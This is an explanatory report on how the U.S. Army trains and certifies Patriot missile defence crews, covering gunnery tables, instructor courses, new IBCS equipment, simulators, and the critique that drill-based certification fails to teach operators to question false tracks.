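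Table XII seems to have been much less routine than the manual implied. In December 2017 an Army lieutenant reported that his battery had become the first in the Pacific to complete a collective Table XII certification on Patriot (Neff (2017), in *Train as you Fight*). During the four-week exercise, the crews fought advanced air battles, reloaded missiles in a hurry and coped with simulated chemical attacks while headquarters kept changing their orders. If this was the first such certification, batteries in the Pacific had not been passing Table XII every year. Either the requirement had changed or units there had been stopping at Table VIII.

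It is hard to find out how well crews did on these tests. In 2008 evaluators recorded scores by hand on check sheets, and the Patriot force had no common database for them. Commanders could report that a battery was certified, but nobody could easily compare its scores with other batteries' or see which mistakes were common.

### Battery trainers, Master Gunners and Top Gun graduates

The battery trainer does most of the daily teaching, preparing newcomers and crews for their tests. Graves and colleagues found that every battery they asked about had appointed a trainer, but the position was unofficial and held in addition to another job. The trainer was usually a senior first lieutenant or a sergeant. One battery, during a period of many personnel changes, appointed a specialist, a rank below sergeant, who was good at teaching.

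Many trainers had received little or no preparation for the role. They relied on their own experience, on material they found in the battery or battalion, or on lessons they wrote themselves. Some commanders took care to choose a very knowledgeable trainer, but two batteries with the same manual could still have taught the same table quite differently. The researchers saw no warrant officers in the job, although warrant officers had the longest schooling on the system.

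The Army's ten-week Patriot Master Gunner Course teaches experienced sergeants to design, run and evaluate training for all twelve tables. In 2014–16, 72 percent of its students graduated. Some battery trainers were graduates, but the Army did not require it. One brigade ran a preparatory class of about two weeks, attended by four sergeants, to improve its candidates' chances, according to the U.S. Army's *69th ADA prepares Soldiers for Patriot Master Gunner Class*.

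The six-week Patriot Top Gun Course is open to selected captains, warrant officers, some majors and first lieutenants about to be promoted. The Army created it partly because of problems that recurred in reports from the Iraq war, according to Fort Sill's *ADA Patriot Top Gun Course*. It teaches officers to plan where Patriot units should go and how they should work with other forces, but the school says it is "not an air battle management course". The school expects graduates to use what they learn to train others.

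The Fires Center of Excellence's *Patriot TOP GUN Individual Student Assessment Plan (ISAP)* (2022) sets out 216 hours of instruction and a pass mark of 90 percent. Students may retake a written exam once but cannot retake the final exercise, which counts for 400 of the course's 1,000 points. In that exercise, they spend two hours presenting a defence plan to a panel of experts and senior officers.

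One module covers the limits of Patriot's software, how IFF works and how the system classifies anti-radiation missiles. This knowledge might have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado. Ordinary crews were supposed to know some of it too, since a 2008 guide for evaluators lists identifying anti-radiation missiles among the subjects to ask them about. But how deeply a crew understands this material probably depends a good deal on whether its battalion has an officer who graduated from Top Gun and finds time to teach.

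Before an overseas mission, a separate evaluation team from the Army's air defence command also tests crews in simulated battles tailored to where they are going.

### New equipment in 2025 and 2026

The Army is replacing some of the equipment on which Patriot crews certify. The Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) connects different types of radars and launchers into one network. According to the trade magazine Tactical Defense Media, the Army intends IBCS to replace the command posts of Patriot, of THAAD (a missile defence system that works at higher altitudes) and of the headquarters above them. In Patriot, the engagement control station is to be replaced by the Engagement Operations Center, the part of IBCS that processes data and handles communications. Soldiers of a Patriot battalion used IBCS in a missile flight test in New Mexico on 2 October 2025 (Pierce, 2025, *U.S. Army Conducts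 Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System*).

These accounts do not describe how the Army certifies IBCS crews, or whether it has written new gunnery tables for them. The old tables could not be reused unchanged, because much of Tables I and II, as 5-7 ADA taught them, concerned the switches, data pages and start-up steps of one van. The air battle tasks should transfer more easily, although a crew that can draw on many radars has to check different information, and can be misled in different ways, than a crew with one radar. Software updates could also become a problem. The U.S. Army's *US Army receives first, complete IBCS delivery* explains that the Army develops IBCS in short cycles so that it can adapt to new threats faster. The software may therefore change after a crew certifies.

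The Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS), the radar that will succeed Patriot's, is at an earlier stage. In the test campaign IFTC 23, the Army connected one LTAMDS to one Engagement Operations Center and four simulated launchers. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, noted that almost all of this testing took place in a simulated environment. A new radar changes what crews see and how often that information is wrong, so they will need practice with the real one to learn how it behaves.

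The Army has also worked on making the existing consoles easier to use. In August 2022 it was testing a new Patriot interface that it expected to shorten training (Dale, 2022, *Air Defenders test newest Patriot Missile upgrades*). The interface could plausibly shorten training for the early tables, where soldiers mostly learn to find the right switch or page. It is less clear whether crews would learn any faster when to doubt the software.

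The Army will use old and new equipment side by side for some time. It planned to equip its first three battalions with IBCS in quick succession and to complete deliveries to the third by July 2025. But Colonel Chris Hill, who manages the project, told Defense Daily that Patriot units are so busy that the Army has to wait until they return from deployment to convert them. The battery that trained for Table VIII at Fort Hood in April 2026 was still using the older AN/MPQ-65 radar.

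## The criticism that certification rewards rote drill

Much of Table VIII is physical work, such as moving and setting up the battery, and drill is a good way to teach it. Hawley and Mares accept this, but they object that the Army teaches and tests the decision to fire in much the same way. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Drill suits tasks whose correct steps somebody can write down in advance.
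2. Deciding whether a track really is what the software reports is not such a task.
3. The Army nevertheless trains and tests crews mainly on set procedures, even for the air battle.
4. A pass therefore shows that a crew can carry out procedures, and is poor evidence that it can judge a doubtful track.

The claims about which tasks suit drill come from research on how people work with machines. Researchers from another part of the Army later investigated whether the Army trains its crews this way.

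### Skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based tasks

Hawley and Mares sort tasks into three kinds, a scheme they take partly from a 1986 book by the engineer Jens Rasmussen.

Skill-based tasks mostly involve handling equipment, and after enough repetition an operator can do them with little thought. Examples include bringing the launchers from standby to operate and finding the right data page on the console.

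In a rule-based task, the operator recognises a familiar situation and follows the procedure for it. Emplacing a launcher and dealing with a misfire are both largely rule-based. 5-7 ADA's crews practised a set procedure for misfires at Tables V and IX.

Knowledge-based tasks are those that procedures don't cover, so the operator has to work out what is happening from an understanding of the system and the wider situation. On 2 April 2003, a battery's display showed a ballistic missile heading straight for the battery. The crew knew how to engage a ballistic missile, but they could not determine from any engagement procedure whether this one existed.

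A routine task can become one that requires judgment. New operators learn "fix or fight" criteria for choosing between repairing a fault and carrying on despite it. When the sky is empty, they can simply apply the criteria. Graves and colleagues regard the choice as a real decision if the fault appears while enemy aircraft are on the screen, because the crew must then judge whether the weakened battery can still deal with the immediate threat.

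Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, explain why a checklist is a poor measure of an air battle. Setting up the system is linear. Step B follows step A, and clear rules govern any branches, so an evaluator can time the crew and count its errors. An air battle has no fixed order of steps, and different sequences of actions can lead to equally good results, so a crew that departs from the expected sequence may have made a mistake or found a better way. They add that a trainee could meet the standard for each task in turn and still be "clueless" about fighting the battle as a whole.

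### Table VIII as a learner's permit

The Patriot Vigilance team interviewed people who knew the system well, and many of them said Table VIII amounted to a learner's permit. Hawley and Mares agree. They think a crew at this stage can handle situations in which "things are as they appear to be", but may struggle when the picture is ambiguous. They also think the Army board meant Table VIII when it complained about the "limited standard" of Patriot crews. The comparison is unflattering to the Army, because Table VIII was the test a unit had to pass before it went to war, and a learner still needs an experienced driver in the next seat.

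This is why Hawley and Mares separate certified crews from qualified ones. They argue that learning to do the job in unfamiliar conditions takes much longer than earning a certificate. They rely on the psychologist Donald Norman's estimate that becoming an entry-level expert in any complex activity takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work. Soldiers in 5-7 ADA had 180 days to pass Table VIII. Adding a 20-week school course brings the total to 320 days, less than half of Norman's two years.

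The 5,000 hours is a round estimate for complex activities in general, not one based on Patriot crews. Hawley and colleagues mention that other psychologists put the figure at 10,000, and that it depends on how one defines an expert. The estimate therefore cannot show that a crew is unfit to fight after 320 days, but it does give reason to doubt that the crew has finished learning by then. Hawley and Mares accept that units may need to certify crews at fixed dates for reporting, provided commanders do not treat the certificate as the end of training.

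Some evidence from Patriot also supports this criticism. In 2005 and 2006, Hawley and Mares watched a unit prepare for a test of new Patriot software. The unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not reach the performance objectives. For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019), Drzymala, Graves and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators. The soldiers said that learning to interpret what the system was showing them took significant training beyond certification. For example, a soldier might know which settings to change after a particular message without knowing how the change would affect the system's performance.

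Hawley later attributed this to training before the 2003 war, which he writes concentrated on getting crews certified so that they could join the unit's rotation of operational crews. In his account, success at drills became the working measure of readiness, and the crews became brittle in the same sense as the software. If he is right, the crew and the software were likely to fail in the same situations, which defeats much of the purpose of having a crew. He knew the system for decades, but he gives no measurements to support this judgment.

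### What the Army Research Institute observed

The best outside check comes from the Army Research Institute, which studies how soldiers learn and behave and is separate from the laboratory where Hawley worked. Between 2014 and 2016, Graves and colleagues interviewed 25 trainers and leaders at the air defence school and 30 more in operational units and the headquarters that certify them. They also watched two events at which a special evaluation team trained and certified battalions for missions overseas. These events were more demanding than an ordinary Table VIII. The battalion's control van and the crews of three or more batteries fought together, with role players acting as higher headquarters.

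Crews fought three or four simulated battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes. Once or twice a day, or in about every other battle, they faced a situation that called for a real decision, which the researchers defined as one where the crew had to analyse and evaluate information and create a solution. The rest of the time, crews prepared and operated the system, read its displays, entered new orders and carried out standard tactics. This work is necessary, but it draws mainly on remembering, understanding and applying what they had already learned.

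When a crew did badly, the trainers ran the same scenario again, or one very like it. Crews tended to repeat the procedural steps they had used before and did not look for new solutions. Graves and colleagues concluded that the aim was to do it right, not necessarily to understand why it was right or how it might apply elsewhere. Rerunning a scenario is a sensible way to practise a procedure, but it is much less useful for teaching a crew to notice that a track is false, because the second time the crew already knows. Hawley and Mares had warned that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same trainees, because they recognise it and start to game it.

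The institute's report also contains evidence against the charge of mindless drill. The people running the simulation were skilled at inserting new but plausible situations at short notice, and sometimes changed a battle in response to what they heard crews say over the radio. Each battle ended with an after-action review, a structured discussion of what had happened and what to change, and later battles returned to the problems found there. Graves and colleagues nonetheless call these events procedural evaluations. Both descriptions can be true, because a crew may be able to deal with a combination of aircraft, missiles and faults it has never seen before by applying standard steps in the right order.

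The count of decisions excludes prioritising tasks and targets, which crews did often. Including it would have raised the count considerably. In a heavy raid, choosing which threats to deal with first may be the most important judgment a crew makes. The low figure is therefore evidence that crews rarely had to question the system's output, but weaker evidence that they rarely had to think.

The team also arrived with expectations. They had read Hawley's work, cited the 2003 shootdowns as the clearest sign of a training problem, and were looking for shortcomings that a new training tool could address. Their observations at the two events are independent evidence, but Hawley's work partly shaped what they looked for.

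Drzymala and colleagues, who observed Patriot training and reviews on nine occasions, also found that the Army mainly taught operators to manipulate the system's settings correctly, and evaluated them mainly on that skill. They recommended teaching operators why the system behaves as it does, which they thought would help more than additional procedures. Graves worked on both studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected teams would be.

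Hawley and colleagues had earlier reported a different problem from rote drill. They complained that much of the training in units resembled free play, in which crews fought through a scenario without close supervision or useful feedback. Such a crew may face plenty of decisions and still learn little from them.

### What 20 soldiers said about their training

The institute also asked 20 soldiers of an air defence brigade at Fort Bragg in North Carolina what their past training had covered, and how often. The soldiers had come to try out a decision trainer that the researchers had built, and they answered before using it. The table shows some of their answers.

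| What the training covered | Often or always | Never or occasionally |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering and understanding procedures | 15 | 5 |
| Applying procedures | 17 | 3 |
| Setting priorities among tracks or targets | 15 | 5 |
| Anticipating the intent of a track or hostile formation | 16 | 4 |
| Acting to counter a wrongly classified track | 14 | 6 |
| Acting to counter a coordinated attack on the battery's defences | 11 | 8 |

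One soldier did not answer the last question. In answer to separate questions, 16 of the 20 said they had learned methods for solving problems, and 13 said they had faced scenarios that tested their critical thinking and had received feedback.

These answers fit badly with the claim that Patriot training consisted of little except drill. Most of the soldiers reported a great deal of training in both procedures and analysis, which was possible because the survey had separate questions about each and none about which took more time. Prioritizing also counted as analysis in the survey, whereas the observers had set it aside, and this probably explains some of the disagreement between them.

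Graves and colleagues thought that commanders in this brigade might have emphasised decision-making, but they had not watched its training and could not tell what the soldiers' answers meant in practice. The sample was also weak, because 13 of the 20 soldiers were specialists, a junior rank, and 11 had been in their current job for six months or less. None was a lieutenant, so the survey missed most of the people who would decide whether to fire.

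The answers about wrong classifications are the most relevant to the 2003 shootdowns. More than a decade later, six of the 20 respondents had practised dealing with such errors only occasionally or never. The other 14 had practised it often or always, which suggests that many crews, but not all, had learned the lesson.

Observation supports a moderate version of the Hawley and Mares argument, that Army training in the mid-2010s gave crews far more practice in following procedure than in questioning the system. The claim that this makes crews worse at judging doubtful tracks is plausible, but it is expert opinion. None of these studies compared crews trained mainly by drill with crews trained in other ways.

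### Drill, speed and the cost of hesitating

The obvious defence of drill is that judgment depends on it. An officer who has to search for the page showing a track's speed has less attention left for deciding what the speed means. Soldiers seem to feel this need too. When Drzymala and colleagues asked which single skill would most improve supervisory control, ten of the 31 answers concerned faster thinking or better learning and memory, eight concerned knowledge of the system, and seven concerned critical or adaptive thinking.

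Hawley and Mares agree that crews need drill before going on to anything harder. Drill produces what they call routine expertise, meaning reliable performance in familiar, unambiguous situations. But they object to stopping there. Citing research on teams by the psychologist Steve Kozlowski, they say that people with only routine expertise have trouble recognising that a situation has changed and that they need to start thinking actively. 5-7 ADA's programme is open to this objection, because its advanced certification repeated the Table VIII tasks in the dark and with a busier air battle.

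The Army could also turn some of the missing judgment into drill, for example by requiring every crew to check a track's speed before firing. Such a rule might well have saved the pilot of the F/A-18, and crews could learn it much faster than they could gain years of experience. But the Army can write rules only for failures it already knows about. Hawley and Mares regard the errors of 2003 as examples of a larger class and expect future wars to produce others, some similar and some different.

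A harder problem is that a ballistic missile may leave the crew about a minute, which seems to rule out deliberation. Hawley and Mares reply that experts seldom deliberate by listing options and scoring each one. They draw on the psychologist Gary Klein's model of recognition-primed decision-making, in which an expert notices cues, recognises a pattern from earlier cases, recalls what to do about it, and imagines how that action would turn out this time. This can happen very fast, and it improves with practice on varied cases.

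This is a good answer for situations that resemble earlier ones. It is less convincing for the F/A-18 shootdown because, by Riggs's account, the crew had never seen a false track like that one. Recognising patterns may have made the crew more confident that the missile was real. They needed to understand how several radars could produce the same false track, or to have the habit of making one more check. Experience contributes to both, but quick recognition alone would not have been enough. In a saturation attack, people cannot judge each engagement, so the crew has to use its judgment earlier, to recognise what kind of attack it faces and decide how far to trust the system in it.

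Then there is the cost of a missed missile, which can far exceed that of a mistaken shot even if the warhead is conventional. Suppose that a friendly aircraft carries two people, and that a missile would kill 50 if the crew let it through. Let p be the probability that the track is a real missile. Holding fire then costs 50p lives on average, and firing costs 2(1 − p). Firing costs fewer lives when

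50p > 2(1 − p), or p > 2/52 ≈ 0.04.

A crew with no way of learning more should therefore fire even if the track is probably a friendly aircraft. The casualty figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that interceptors never miss. It also leaves out later effects, such as pilots beginning to treat Patriot batteries as a threat. Still, it shows why an army might prefer crews that fire promptly, and why training that only made crews hesitant could lead to more deaths.

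The calculation changes if the crew has time to learn more. Suppose that checking the track's speed takes five seconds and the battery can still intercept the missile afterwards. The check then does no harm and may save the two airmen. A well-trained crew would know which check to make and how long it could safely wait, and would otherwise fire as promptly as before.

### Restrictive rules and the difficulty of testing judgment

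A crew can only exercise judgment if its orders allow it to. For some of the missions that Graves and colleagues studied, the rules of engagement prescribed exact permissions and steps for particular situations. Crews had to follow procedures or request approval from headquarters where they might otherwise have made their own choices. The Army also had reasons to discourage improvisation, since an inexperienced officer who improvises can cause a disaster. Most of the soldiers whom Drzymala and colleagues interviewed did not find it difficult to identify tracks as long as they followed the established procedures. Several people take part in identifying each track.

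If commanders make the important decisions, it is reasonable to train crews to carry them out accurately. This is probably the best argument for the existing approach, but it holds only while the chain of command is working. The soldiers expected trouble when the main communications failed or when several tasks arrived at once. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a poor link to its battalion and fired in self-defence. Hawley adds that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to obtain the Air Force's permission. Even when a distant commander does decide, the commander depends partly on the crew to report that something on the screen looks wrong.

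Judgment is also harder to test than drill. Evaluators can agree on whether a soldier chocked the wheels of a truck, but Graves and colleagues found that Patriot experts rarely agreed on every aspect of how to think through an air battle. The experts had no standard set of good practices for making decisions. They often said that judgment would come with experience of many situations, but did not specify which situations or skills. An army that replaced its check sheets with a test of judgment would first have to decide what counted as a good answer.

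Hawley and colleagues propose standards for the whole job, or for substantial parts of it, rather than for each small task. To some extent the Army already had them. Under the 2008 score sheet for the air battle, a crew that engaged a friendly aircraft failed, however well it had followed the steps, and Drzymala and colleagues report that evaluators often look at results such as whether the crew destroyed an incoming missile. So certification tested more than procedure. But a result reveals judgment only if the scenario requires it. When every label on the screen is correct, a crew that believes the screen without thinking gets the same marks as one that checks. An evaluator can tell the two apart only by including some wrong labels without warning the crew.

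## Simulators, scenarios and preparation for rare events

A trainer needs a device that can display a wrong label to test whether a crew will question it. Raytheon's trainer in Kuwait lacked such a device in 2003. The Army has several kinds of Patriot simulator, and how much of the real system each contains determines which errors a crew can encounter in training.

### The training devices

The Troop Proficiency Trainer is software inside the battery's own equipment that shows simulated air battles on the consoles the crew would use in war. According to *Training Devices and Aerial Targets*, a chapter of an older Army manual, crews use it to practise detecting, identifying and engaging targets, including under electronic jamming. They can do this wherever they have their van. A corporal on a deployed Patriot crew told AFCENT, the US Air Force command for the Middle East, that the crew got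 a lot of practice this way. But the tracks in a simulated battle, including any misleading ones, come from a scenario that someone has written. Interference between real radars, which may have caused the false tracks of 2003, would not appear unless the writer included it.

For its school, the Army had a larger device called the Conduct of Fire Trainer, with one instructor station and eight student consoles copied from the battery and battalion vans. It ran the same training software and could simulate up to four battalions, so tactical directors and battery crews could train together. Weirauch's *Modernize the System* describes a more compact device, the Reconfigurable Table Top Trainer, which runs on ordinary computers with two 30-inch touch screens and can train several crews at once. Raytheon's head of Patriot training devices told Weirauch that it uses part of Patriot's operational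 software, so that updates reach the trainer without delay. If updates arrived late, crews might learn to watch for errors that had already been fixed and miss new ones.

The flight mission simulator is probably the most realistic of the devices. It is a hardware-in-the-loop system, meaning that real Patriot hardware and software process the simulated targets. Testers can load it with many missiles and friendly aircraft at once, which may reveal faults that a test with fewer targets would miss. For years they had only one simulator, and after the 2003 war DOT&E reported that this had limited an earlier operational test to one battery at a time. It also reported that early data from Iraq suggested a need for one or two more simulators.

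In 2006 the Army still had only one simulator for the operational test of Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), a major release of Patriot software. In its report for that year, *PATRIOT / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, DOT&E also asked the Army to make the simulators model IFF and electronic countermeasures, presumably because the existing one did not do so adequately.

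Both gaps are relevant to the errors of 2003. Failed IFF contributed to the loss of the Tornado, and before the F/A-18 shootdown several batteries seemed to confirm the same missile. With one simulator, testers could not feed a battalion matching reports from two batteries. DOT&E reported that by 2010 they had used two synchronised simulators in an operational test for the first time, which gave the battalion a combined air picture. It also reported that the test of PDB-8, a later release, included a phase with the mobile version of the simulator. DOT&E expected these simulators to be useful for training too, but most crews are unlikely to have trained on them while testers had only one or two.

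Crews can also train on live air traffic, the real aircraft their radar is tracking. Real pilots leave their planned routes and real IFF sets fail without anyone having to script it. Live traffic contains no enemy missiles, so training software would have to add simulated ones to the display. DOT&E wanted Patriot tested during large exercises with many types of American and allied aircraft. It said that in 2006 this was the only one of the previous year's recommendations the Army had not acted on.

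### Simulation in 2025 and 2026

The Army now wants to move training out of separate simulators and into the equipment that soldiers fight with. Amit Kapadia, an Army chief engineer for simulation, described this aim at a conference in London, as reported by Magnuson (2026) in *Army Moving Toward ‘Embedded Training’ to Blend Live, Simulated Exercises*. The idea is not new for Patriot, whose Troop Proficiency Trainer already works this way. Fort Sill still has separate devices. Visiting school students tried one, the Integrated Command and Fire Control Trainer, in February 2026, as shown in a photograph by Johnson (2026) in *Lawton Public Schools AIM Program Visits Fort Sill*. The caption does not name a weapon, but the device's name suggests a link with IBCS.

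Some of the newer exercises include other services. Aronson, in *Eyes on the skies*, describes SPARTAN SHIELD 25-2, a virtual exercise that simulated an attack and included Patriot. It certified the Army fire control officers who coordinate air defence engagements with the Air Force's control centres. They practised engaging in time, avoiding unnecessary shots and preventing fratricide. An Army evaluator said that, outside real operations, this was their only chance to train with those centres. The exercise addresses the isolation of the 2003 batteries at the level of the coordinating officers, but it did not certify the crews at battery consoles.

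The Pentagon has also planned training centres in Europe and the Indo-Pacific that would put simulators for Patriot, Aegis and several combat aircraft in one building, according to Halldale's *Showing the US Military Simulation and Training Community the Money*. If pilots in those simulators flew the friendly aircraft, a Patriot crew would have to deal with the pilots' mistakes as well as its own.

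How realistic a simulator has to be depends on what the crew is learning. Fort Sill's Cognitive Air Defense Training Systems reproduce a whole battalion's equipment. A warrant officer quoted in the U.S. Army's *Simulator helps ADA students train for fight* called the mock-ups "schematically perfect" and thought the subject was hard to learn in two dimensions. Graves and colleagues concluded that training in decision-making may not require a close copy of the system, as long as the problems are plausible. Their evidence is thin, because they relied on soldiers' ratings of a desktop trainer that showed still pictures of the radar screen.

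Both views can be right, because a soldier learning to set up a radar needs equipment of the right size and shape, while an officer judging a doubtful track mainly needs the information the display would show. But that information has to include the kinds of errors the real system makes, because a crew trained only on correctly labelled tracks would learn nothing about false ones, even in a perfect copy of the van.

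### Writing a scenario with a false missile track

Hawley and Mares define training as job-relevant practice with feedback, and they insist that a simulator alone is not training. In air defence, scenarios make up most of the curriculum. They set out a cycle for designing these scenarios, adapted from Cannon-Bowers and colleagues (1998). A false missile track among friendly aircraft is a useful example of a scenario.

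The designer begins with a job analysis, which lists the crew's tasks and the skills they require. If the list includes engaging a ballistic missile but not deciding whether a missile track is real, the training will probably never include false tracks. The designer next turns the skill of judging tracks into a learning objective. The objective might be that, when a missile track conflicts with other evidence, the crew checks the track's flight data and decides whether it is real while there is still time to intercept a missile.

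The objective then determines the events in the script. Suppose a battery is defending an airfield. Over 40 minutes, eight pairs of friendly aircraft return to it, one of them with a broken IFF. Two real ballistic missiles also arrive. Between the two arrivals, the display shows one of the returning aircraft as a third missile heading for the battery, and a neighbouring battery reports the same thing. The track is moving at 250 metres a second, like an aircraft, while the real missiles travel at 1.5 kilometres a second. The battalion knows that two aircraft are due on that route, but will mention it only if the crew asks. Nobody has warned the crew to expect anything odd.

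The designer has to decide what to measure before anyone runs the scenario. Hawley and Mares want a performance measure that lets an evaluator tell unambiguously whether the crew performed a task, and a standard for whether the crew performed it well enough. The outcome of the engagement is a poor measure because a crew can get the right result for a bad reason.

| What the crew does | If the track is an aircraft | If the track is a real missile |
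|---|---|---|
| Checks the data and decides correctly | Holds fire for a good reason | Fires in time for a good reason |
| Fires without checking | Shoots at a friendly aircraft | Stops the missile, but would also have shot at an aircraft |
| Holds fire without checking | Spares the aircraft, but would also have let a missile through | Lets the missile through |

The evaluator therefore has to record whether anyone looked at the track's speed before the decision, how many seconds this took and what the crew asked the battalion. The score should also cover how the crew handles the real missiles. A crew that spares the aircraft because it hesitates over everything should fail if a missile gets through. So should a crew that overlooks the next missile because it is absorbed in the doubtful track.

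One run says little about a crew's reliability. A crew that catches only half of all false tracks has a 50 percent chance of passing a single run. Its chance of passing three different runs, if each is independent of the others, is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125,

or one in eight.

If the crew fires at the aircraft, the instructors next work out why. The officer may not have found the right data page in time, in which case more drill would help. Or the officer may have seen the speed but trusted the neighbouring battery's report more. Working the switches faster would not help that officer, who needs to learn how two radars can share an error.

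Hawley and Mares want the after-action review to explain to trainees why their actions were right or wrong, not just replay events, because the review is meant to correct their understanding of how the system works. Feedback should come immediately, and the crew should then practise what it did poorly until it performs acceptably.

### Why a scenario wears out

A scenario also loses training value when a crew repeats it. On the first run, the crew has to notice that the third apparent missile, in the twentieth minute, is really an aircraft. On the second, someone may remember this. By the third or fourth, the crew can hold fire without opening the flight data. Its score improves, although it has learned nothing that would help with the next false track. Hawley and Mares cite no experiment for their limit of about three uses, and the limit presumably varies with how memorable the scenario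 is and how long the crew waits between runs.

A designer can make the material last longer by keeping the problem and changing the details. In a second version, the false track might have the speed of a missile, but a neighbouring battery with a clear view of the same area sees nothing. In a third, the speed and the other battery's report are both consistent with a missile, and the missile is real. A crew that has seen all three cannot rely on one memorised answer, so it has to keep checking. Someone has to write these versions. Graves and colleagues met two civilian employees at the air defence school who worked on the Table Top Trainer, and the school kept such staff partly to develop customised training packages for units.

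### SPEAR evaluations before deployment

A live opponent can also help keep crews from memorising scenarios. The 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command runs a Standardized Patriot Evaluation and Assessment Reporting (SPEAR) event for Patriot battalions before they go overseas. Graves and colleagues observed two of these certification events. The command supplied a core staff and borrowed warrant officers and sergeants from its Patriot battalions. Contractors, all retired Patriot warrant officers or sergeants, operated the simulation.

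The team based the battles on the gunnery tables but adapted them to the coming mission, using the likely enemy's aircraft and missiles, the local terrain and airspace, and the rules of engagement the unit would follow. In some battles the crews had to cope with degraded equipment or communications, and in others they wore protective gear against chemical and other unconventional weapons. Observers watched from the vans and simulation terminals, listened to the radio and reviewed recordings.

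The operators could change a battle while it was under way, so a crew could not simply memorise it. SPEAR therefore came close to providing the "unbriefed surprises" that the Defense Science Board had requested after 2003, except when the team reran a battle that had gone badly.

A SPEAR event could last up to two weeks, sometimes with a break in the middle for the unit to practise what it had got wrong. If a crew fought three or four battles a day for ten days, it would fight 30 to 40. To keep the scenarios fresh by using each only three times, the team would need 10 to 14 of them. Graves and colleagues observed one or two real decisions a day, a rate that would give the crew 10 to 20 over the event. Patriot experts gave the researchers nine kinds of situation that call for such decisions, including a wrongly classified track. If the team used all nine equally often, a crew would meet a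 wrong classification once or twice during the event. This estimate assumes ten days of battles and an even spread of situations, but it suggests that even intensive training provides little practice on any one kind of error.

Public results show little about how crews handle such tracks. *ADA unit completes evaluation exercise* (Robertson, 2014) describes how a battalion at Fort Sill took a written test and fought simulated battles in 2014 under evaluators from other brigades. One of its warrant officers said the battalion scored 94 percent. The score is more credible because outside evaluators have less reason to be lenient than a unit's own trainers. But Robertson does not report how many of the labels in those battles were wrong.

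### The rare-event problem

When surprises are added to training, crews may learn to handle only the ones they are shown. Hawley and Mares support the Defense Science Board's request but warn that it will not be enough if trainees assume the examples are representative. A crew that has practised on aircraft labelled as missiles may come to think that system errors always take this form. The next error could be a real missile labelled as something harmless, and the habit of doubting missile labels would not help the crew catch it.

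Their remedy is long practice with immediate feedback, in scenarios that become steadily more varied and difficult. They expect the ability to handle new problems to develop naturally from this practice. They rely on research into team training, not on a trial with Patriot crews, so it remains uncertain how well practice on one set of surprises prepares a crew for a different set.

The timing of exercises is unrealistic too. At SPEAR, a crew fought simulated battles for one to three hours a day, whereas US Patriot units fired on only 11 targets during the entire 2003 invasion. A crew in a simulated battle knows that an attack is coming within minutes, so the exercise cannot test whether the crew would notice an attack after three quiet weeks. People are also worse at spotting things that rarely appear.

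Frequent errors in training can distort a crew's judgment in a less obvious way. Suppose that half of all missile labels in training are false, but only one in 20 is false in war. The crew finds a piece of ambiguous evidence, such as an unusual flight path, that is twice as likely with a false track as with a real missile. Multiplying the odds of a false track by two gives:

- In training: 1:1 becomes 2:1, so the track is false with a probability of 2/3, or 67 percent.
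- In war: 1:19 becomes 2:19, so the track is false with a probability of 2/21, or about 10 percent.

Given the same evidence, a track that is probably false in training is probably real in war, so a crew that carried its training habits into combat might hold fire on a real missile. The rates are invented, but the problem arises whenever errors are much more common in exercises than on duty.

Simulator designers cannot simply use the real rate of false missile tracks. If a crew on duty met one in 500 hours, it would see one about every 62 eight-hour shifts, and a simulator running at that rate would need two months of daily shifts to give the crew one chance to learn.

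Separating the two kinds of practice would make more sense. Short sessions with many false tracks could teach a crew which checks to make, as long as the trainers explained afterwards how much rarer such tracks are on duty. An occasional long watch, with hours of ordinary traffic and perhaps one surprise, could test whether the crew still made those checks when it had no reason to expect trouble. The Troop Proficiency Trainer might be able to run such a watch in the battery's own van. But the battery would lose a crew and a van for a whole shift to get one observation, which units that deploy as often as Patriot's would find hard to justify.

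## Teaching judgment to Patriot crews

In reports from 2006 and 2007, Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory proposed training Patriot crews in two stages. Crews would first learn to fight ordinary air battles reliably, then spend much longer on battles that are confusing in ways nobody has warned them about. The Army Research Institute later built a desktop trainer with a similar aim and tried it on 20 soldiers. This appears to be the only published trial of a tool for teaching judgment to Patriot crews.

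### Routine expertise first

Hawley and Mares split the routine stage into two parts. In the first, which could take place at a school, individuals learn the basic ideas of air defence, how to operate the equipment and roughly how to fight an air battle. At the end of this part they are not yet ready to serve on a crew. In the second, they train as a crew, practising standard battles with "no tricks and few ambiguities" until they are proficient. Hawley and Mares call a crew that has reached this point a novice crew.

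They admit that this looks much like what the Army already did. Their changes mostly concern quality. Instructors should have done the job well and recently, and should be able to teach. The length of training should depend on how long people need to reach the standard rather than on the schedule.

The programme fits the existing gunnery tables quite well. In 5-7 ADA's version, soldiers train individually in Tables I to IV and become a novice crew in Tables V to VIII. The adaptive stage would begin at Table IX and continue for as long as a soldier stayed in the unit, so serious training would no longer end at Table XII.

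### Then adaptive expertise

Adaptive expertise is the ability to notice that a situation is not routine and to work out what to do. Hawley and Mares expect crews to develop it by working through increasingly varied and difficult problems, getting immediate feedback from an expert, and training together with the same members.

Immediate feedback lets a coach correct a crew that has hit a real missile without checking it, before firing unchecked becomes a habit.

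Feedback also shapes a trainee's mental model, the internal picture a person has of how something works. Hawley and colleagues warn that trainees who are not given a good model will make up their own, which may be wrong. They draw on Norman, the psychologist behind the 5,000-hour estimate, who describes three phases of learning. People first accumulate facts, then turn them into skill through practice, and finally reorganise what they know into a better picture of the whole. The last phase requires reflection, such as comparing cases and studying the subject in depth, so fighting more simulated battles is not enough. Hawley and Mares suggest that reading and the battalion's tactical seminars could help with this last phase.

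The case for intact crews rests on Kozlowski's research on teams. People who train together learn what the others need and can cover for them. For example, if a tactical control officer stops to examine a doubtful track during a raid, an assistant who knows the officer well will take over the other tracks without being asked. Hawley and Mares think that where the Army cannot keep crews together, training in crew coordination could make up for some of the loss.

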